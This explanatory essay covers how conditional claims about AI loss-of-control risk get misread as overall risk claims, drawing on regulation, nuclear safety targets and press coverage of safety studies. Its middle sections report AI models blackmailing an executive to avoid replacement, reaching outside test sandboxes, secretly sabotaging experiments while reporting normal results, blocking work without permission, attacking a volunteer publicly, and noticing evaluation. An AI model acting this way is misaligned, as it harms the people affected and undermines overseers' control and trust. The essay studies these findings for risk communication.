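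The Code also requires part of a conditional showing, though a signatory doesn't have to assume that the model has harmful goals and show that it would fail to achieve them. The signatory must report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities, which should show how much the safeguards contribute. It must add a safety margin that allows for undetected abilities and for a person or the model itself getting past the safeguards, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

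In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to describe a process. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will contribute to severe harm. The California Assembly's analysis puts the casualty threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the definition covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" requires a judgement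 about likelihood, but the law attaches no number to it.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage such risks. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If a company states only that the risk is very low in its assessment, it can do the same in the summary it sends.

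New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The stricter version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that is hard to apply without some view of overall risk. Later amendments brought the act close to California's.

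Different documents may also use the same words for different harms, so a "low" risk rating in one can't simply be copied into another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the AI Act, says that its Preparedness Framework may define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic's risk reports use "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company deals with the statutory definitions separately.

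### Setting both kinds of target

American nuclear regulation has targets for both an accident and what follows it. For new reactor designs, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three goals:

- Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.
- If it does happen, the chance that the containment fails should be below about 10%.
- A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation.

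Core damage corresponds roughly to a model having harmful goals, containment failure to the model succeeding, and a large release to the resulting harm. The third safety goal is stricter than the first two combined. A design that only just met the first two could have a containment failure once in 100,000 years, so it would meet the third only if at most one in ten of those failures led to a large release.

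These figures are goals, not legal limits. The Commission's 1986 policy sets goals for the risk to people living near a plant, and the core damage figure is a benchmark for meeting them. The regulations require the designer of a new reactor to submit a probabilistic risk assessment, and staff compare the results with the goals. When the Commission approved the containment figure in 1990, it told staff not to impose the figure as a requirement in itself or let it discourage accident prevention.

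The second instruction addresses a problem with conditional targets. Suppose a reactor design would have 100 core damage accidents in ten million years, and containment would fail in five of them, or 5%. Engineers then find a way to prevent 80 of the accidents that the building would have contained. That leaves 20 accidents and the same five failures, so the failure rate is now 25%. The plant is safer, but it now misses the containment goal it used to meet. Removing crude misalignment can shift an AI developer's figures in the same way. A regulator should therefore treat a missed conditional target as a reason to investigate, and check whether the absolute number of dangerous cases has changed.

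A conditional target limits the damage from being wrong about the first factor, the chance that a model has harmful goals. One developer might estimate that chance at 0.01%, and the chance that a model with such goals would succeed in causing harm at 90%. Another might estimate 0.9% and 1%. Both have an overall risk of 0.009%. If both models turn out to have harmful goals, the first developer faces a 90% chance of the harm and the second a 1% chance, provided its estimate for the safeguards still holds after that discovery.

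AI developers are not ready to use such targets the way nuclear engineers do. A reactor's designer can combine failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies that have run for decades, and these parts don't cause accidents deliberately, as a model with harmful goals might. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. For now, a pair of targets would be more useful for making a developer defend each estimate separately than for certifying that the developer had met them.

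### Can anyone estimate the chance of harmful goals?

Critics of overall figures have a strong case, because people can draw very different values of P(M) from the same evidence. Two analysts might both start at 10% and then see a model pass every test. An analyst who thinks the tests would have caught 90% of models with harmful goals would lower the estimate to about 1%, while one who thinks they would have caught only 20% would lower it to about 8%. More tests of the same kind may not bring their estimates together, because the analysts disagree about how well those tests work.

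Outsiders can resolve only part of such a dispute. Mowshowitz found many of the claims in Anthropic's August report hard to evaluate from outside, especially those that rely on the company's experiments with harmful training and on how it trained these models. These are two of the report's four reasons for thinking that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not. METR's later review relied on Anthropic's account of the facts.

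A developer also has an incentive to estimate a low P(M), because a low estimate lets it release a model without paying for stronger safeguards. Nobody can easily disprove that estimate before something goes wrong.

The usual reply is that the decision implies an estimate even if nobody gives one. Suppose a company gives a model access that is worth $1 million, knowing that a model with harmful goals would have a 5% chance of using it to do $10 billion of damage. By the break-even calculation, this makes sense on average only if the chance that the model has harmful goals is below 0.2%. The company is relying on this being true, even if nobody there has written the figure down. A company that refuses the same access because of the risk of sabotage is acting as though the chance is higher.

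This reply is limited, because the decision shows only whether the company is acting as if the chance of harmful goals is above or below 0.2%, and the company may have made it out of habit or because a competitor had done the same. Working out the implied figure is still useful, because people who can't say whether the chance is 0.01% or 1% may be able to say whether they would stake $10 billion of other people's money on its being below 0.2%. If they wouldn't, they can reduce the access or strengthen the safeguards until they believe the figure they are relying on.

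## Where are conditional claims mistaken for overall ones?

The confusion usually begins when somebody shortens a claim. A developer reports what a model did in a particular test, or what it could do if it had harmful goals. A headline, a summary or the developer's own next sentence then leaves out the condition, and the claim looks like a statement about overall risk.

### A provoked rate read as an ordinary one

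The best-known case is a 2025 blackmail experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers, each playing an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests, but learned from emails that the company was abandoning that aim. It also learned that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

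Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that any successor would make the same decision. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models, Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.6, more likely to behave harmfully. Each rate comes from 100 runs of one prompt.

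When the researchers changed the situation, the rate for Opus 4 changed with it.

| Situation | Runs in which Opus 4 used blackmail |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement and a conflict of goals | 96% |
| The same, with direct instructions against such behaviour | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither | 0% |

In another version, the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The rate across all 500 runs cannot have been above about 30%, even if the model used blackmail every time it didn't say which it was. Because the rate varied this much with the situation, a newspaper reporting a blackmail rate for Opus 4 would also need to describe the situation in which it was measured.

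Some news reports did describe the experimental setup. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' warning that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The Jerusalem Post mentioned the simulated company and the triggers, but reported blackmail and similar misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". Anthropic had found blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. The newspaper's wording suggests that Anthropic tested many different scenarios and found misconduct in nearly all of them.

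The Decoder reported that Anthropic had concluded such behaviour "isn't a rare glitch", but also noted that the scenarios were artificial. The phrase is fair if it means that many developers' models behaved this way in these scenarios, but wrong as an estimate of how often they do so in ordinary use, because Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which it had happened.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a case in which a volunteer declined to add an AI agent's code to a public software project. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. Coercion by an AI agent can therefore happen outside a test, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

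A much lower figure from November 2026 is also conditional on the test setup. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that in this test Anthropic gives the model a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it.

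The 3.1% rate applies only to tempting scenarios, and most ordinary tasks contain no such temptation. If one task in 10,000 combined a leaky sandbox with something useful outside, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would use the outside material in about three tasks per million. Over ten million tasks, that would still be about 31 cases. The real number could be lower, because the test ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's products, or higher, if the model behaved better in the test because it suspected it was being tested.

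The word "escape" can also mislead. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, uses it in the headline, but Anthropic measures several steps separately. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports them separately too. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside their sandboxes, or tried to, in 21% to 32%. They used what they found without good reason in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 therefore made or attempted contact with the outside in at least a fifth of these scenarios, though someone who read only "fewer sandbox escapes" might think it hardly ever leaves its sandbox.

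Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, puts both findings in one headline by adding that newer models "rarely misuse what they find". 杨 also reports Anthropic's warning that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use. As with blackmail, the rate depended on the prompt. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission.

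### A clean score read as a cure

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the 2025 blackmail test, meaning that it never used blackmail there. Bölling, in *Anthropic finds answer*, writes that "the problem is now considered solved" and that the models "no longer blackmail in any case", though the English text is a translation from German, which may have sharpened the wording. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the same result for Haiku 4.5 but limits the claim to no attempt at blackmail "in any tested scenario".

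Anthropic's post describes fully aligning highly intelligent models as "still an unsolved problem" and says the company's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. According to the post, perfect test scores can mislead, because training a model on prompts very similar to the test can greatly reduce blackmail without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on artificial temptations, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

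Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, raises another doubt. In its system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results from an expanded version of the test because the model had often remarked that it was being evaluated. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models for different failures. In one simulation, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing the key data with zeros and reporting a normal result. None of the Claude models did this, but Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team that it had. No one would have expected this from the blackmail tests, which it passed every time.

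Lynch and colleagues also warn that these rates come from a deliberate search for failures, that they tailored some details of the tests to particular models, and that they ran too few trials to rank one model against another. A model that showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

Bölling's "solved" also leaves out that Anthropic's reassurance depends partly on the models' limited ability. Anthropic writes that models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, which is close to the engineer's claim that a model with harmful goals could not succeed. Readers who believe the problem is solved will think the models are aligned, and will not realise that they are also relying on the models' limits, which may not last.

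### A possible danger read as a forecast

METR's spring 2026 verdict was that agents inside the four companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" for small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. Wiblin (2026), introducing a video about METR's report, tells readers that AI models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start minimal deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals".

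The restatement omits "plausibly", turns a finding about February and March into a claim about the present, and attributes goals of their own to the models. METR's evidence on motive was mostly about agents cheating on hard tasks. A reader who saw only the restatement could reasonably conclude that AI systems were already plotting inside these companies.

A few lines later, the same introduction errs in the other direction. It says models were so bad at key parts of the process that "they can't cause meaningful damage for now". METR claimed only that agents could not sustain a large operation, which left open what they might damage in a short time or by another route. Wiblin later mentions one such possibility, that a model might plant vulnerabilities before anyone caught it, though the company would find and undo most of them.

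The full transcript corrects both impressions. In it, Wiblin gives the more ordinary motive, getting extra computing power for an assigned task, and calls METR's conclusion narrow. The page describes the report well for anyone who reads all of it, but its two opening sentences would give two readers opposite ideas of the risk.

The word "rogue" can lead to the same mistake. METR uses it for any unauthorised deployment, whatever the agents' reason, but in ordinary English it suggests rebellion. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered the UK's tests of Mythos 5 and other models in August under the heading "AI agents went 'rogue' again". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to such language as unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues.

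The headline was right that the incident was serious, since the agents acted without permission against real people. But a reader who takes "rogue" to mean hostile will treat the incident as proof of harmful goals, and Anthropic does not explain it that way.

Headlines with "could" have a similar effect. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reports that in certain tests of computer use, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other crimes. The article also explains that the risk assessment mostly concerned actions that models take by themselves, a risk Anthropic judged "low, but not negligible". This is a different risk from the one in the headline, which is people misusing the model. Because "could" can describe anything from a remote possibility to a likely event, readers can't judge from the headline how worried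 to be.

### A low rating read as an inability

Secondhand accounts can also misstate what ratings of overall risk measure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in February, Anthropic gave its models a "very low" chance of causing this type of harm, and that the August report raised the level to "low". But the August rating was for expected harm, not the chance of harm.

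SiliconANGLE also describes the category as "smaller hazards", in contrast to catastrophic ones, but Anthropic's rating was for catastrophic harm. Together, the two changes suggest that the models had little chance of causing even modest damage, but Claude models had by then broken into several organisations' systems.

A reader of SiliconANGLE might easily conclude that the models could do no harm even if they tried, though SiliconANGLE does not claim this. That conclusion would be a mistake, because a low risk rating can rest largely on evidence about a model's goals. Axios reports that much of Anthropic's confidence about Opus 4.6 came from its similarity to earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. That evidence makes an attempt less likely, but it gives no reason to think an attempt would fail.

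Assessors can agree that a model's risk is low and still worry about one of its abilities. For example, METR accepted the low rating for Anthropic's July models but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

### One model's result carried to the next

Developers themselves sometimes extend a finding beyond the models it covered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and cites the August risk report. That report assessed Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. The card's summary compares Opus 5.5 mostly with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, neither of which the August rating covered.

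The extension may well be sound, since Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from its recent predecessors on many tests. But the verdict for Opus 5.5 then also depends on the claim that nothing relevant has changed, and a reader of the quoted sentence would not know to question that claim.

Small changes can also accumulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the next alignment risk update "as a delta", meaning a statement of what has changed since the last assessment. If each of five releases raised a harmful model's chance of success by a fifth, every update could truthfully describe a modest change. After the fifth release, though, the chance would be about two and a half times as high as at the company's last full assessment.

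A finding about one product may not apply to another, even when both use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Evidence about the model's tendencies probably applies to both products, but an estimate of its chance of success does not, because that chance depends on which safeguards are running.

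METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research shows how to avoid this problem. The summary gives the date of the observations (23 September) and their basis (access through Anthropic's API and some information from the company). It identifies the exact version tested, which another METR report calls "Model 3 Early", and refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Readers can therefore see what would have to be the same for the result to apply to another model.

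### How far the original wording is to blame

Some of these errors come partly from the sources journalists used. Bölling's claim that Claude models no longer use blackmail in any situation closely follows Anthropic's post, which said the models had a perfect score on the evaluation, "that is, the models never engage in blackmail". The second half of that sentence omits the first half's limit to the evaluation. Anthropic's statement that alignment remains unsolved comes at the end of the post, after several pages of encouraging results.

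In the 2025 study, Anthropic put a chart of blackmail rates near the top and explained much further down that it had tuned the prompts to raise those rates. The opening summary did say that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

One weakness of METR's wording is that it uses a phrase associated with murder suspects, "means, motive, and opportunity", and conveys nearly all the uncertainty with one adverb, "plausibly". O'Rahilly and Kaviani are more careful because they put "deliberately tempting scenarios" in the same sentence as the rates, so anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the condition.

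There is still a good case for short verbal ratings. Almost nobody will read the whole August report, and if Anthropic doesn't supply a one-line verdict, somebody else will write one. "Low" is hard to misquote, and it answers most people's main question, which is how worried they should be about the model overall. Numbers can be more misleading. News outlets were still repeating the 96% figure after newer Claude models had stopped behaving that way. Reporters also noticed at once when "very low" became "low", but they might have missed a revised estimate in an appendix.

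A rating of overall risk is still roughly meaningful without its supporting argument. Conditional findings such as "it could not make a deployment robust" or "it used blackmail in 96% of runs" mean very little without their circumstances, so whoever writes the summary needs to include them.

### A template for an unambiguous claim

A claim about loss of control is hard to misread if it specifies seven things.

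| Part of the claim | What the writer should specify |
|---|---|
| Model | The name and version |
| Access | What the model can reach and do, and for whom |
| Safeguards | Which ones are running |
| Assumed goals | Whether the claim assumes harmful goals, and of what kind |
| Harm | The outcome in question and how severe it is |
| Period | The dates or the amount of use that the claim covers |
| Chance of harmful goals | Whether the figure or rating includes it |

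The last part does the most to prevent confusion, because it shows which of the two kinds of claim the writer is making.

The system card's statement that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" names the harm but leaves most of the rest to the reader. A fuller version might be:

Anthropic rates the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as low. The rating covers use by staff and customers from 22 September 2026 until the next risk report, with the usual monitoring and classifiers running. It includes the chance that the model has harmful goals rather than assuming that it does, so it doesn't show that a model with harmful goals would fail to cause such harm. The August report gave the same rating to Mythos 5 and Model 2, and Anthropic extends it to Opus 5.5 because the models' relevant abilities and tendencies are similar.

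The period, the safeguards and the reason for extending the verdict are guesses that only Anthropic could confirm. The new version is also more than ten times as long as the original, and a busy reporter would cut most of it.

If a headline has room for only a few more words, the most useful addition is the main reason for the rating, such as "low, mainly because harmful goals are unlikely" or "low, mainly because a model with harmful goals would fail." If evidence of harmful goals later appears, the first rating would need immediate revision, while the second might still hold.
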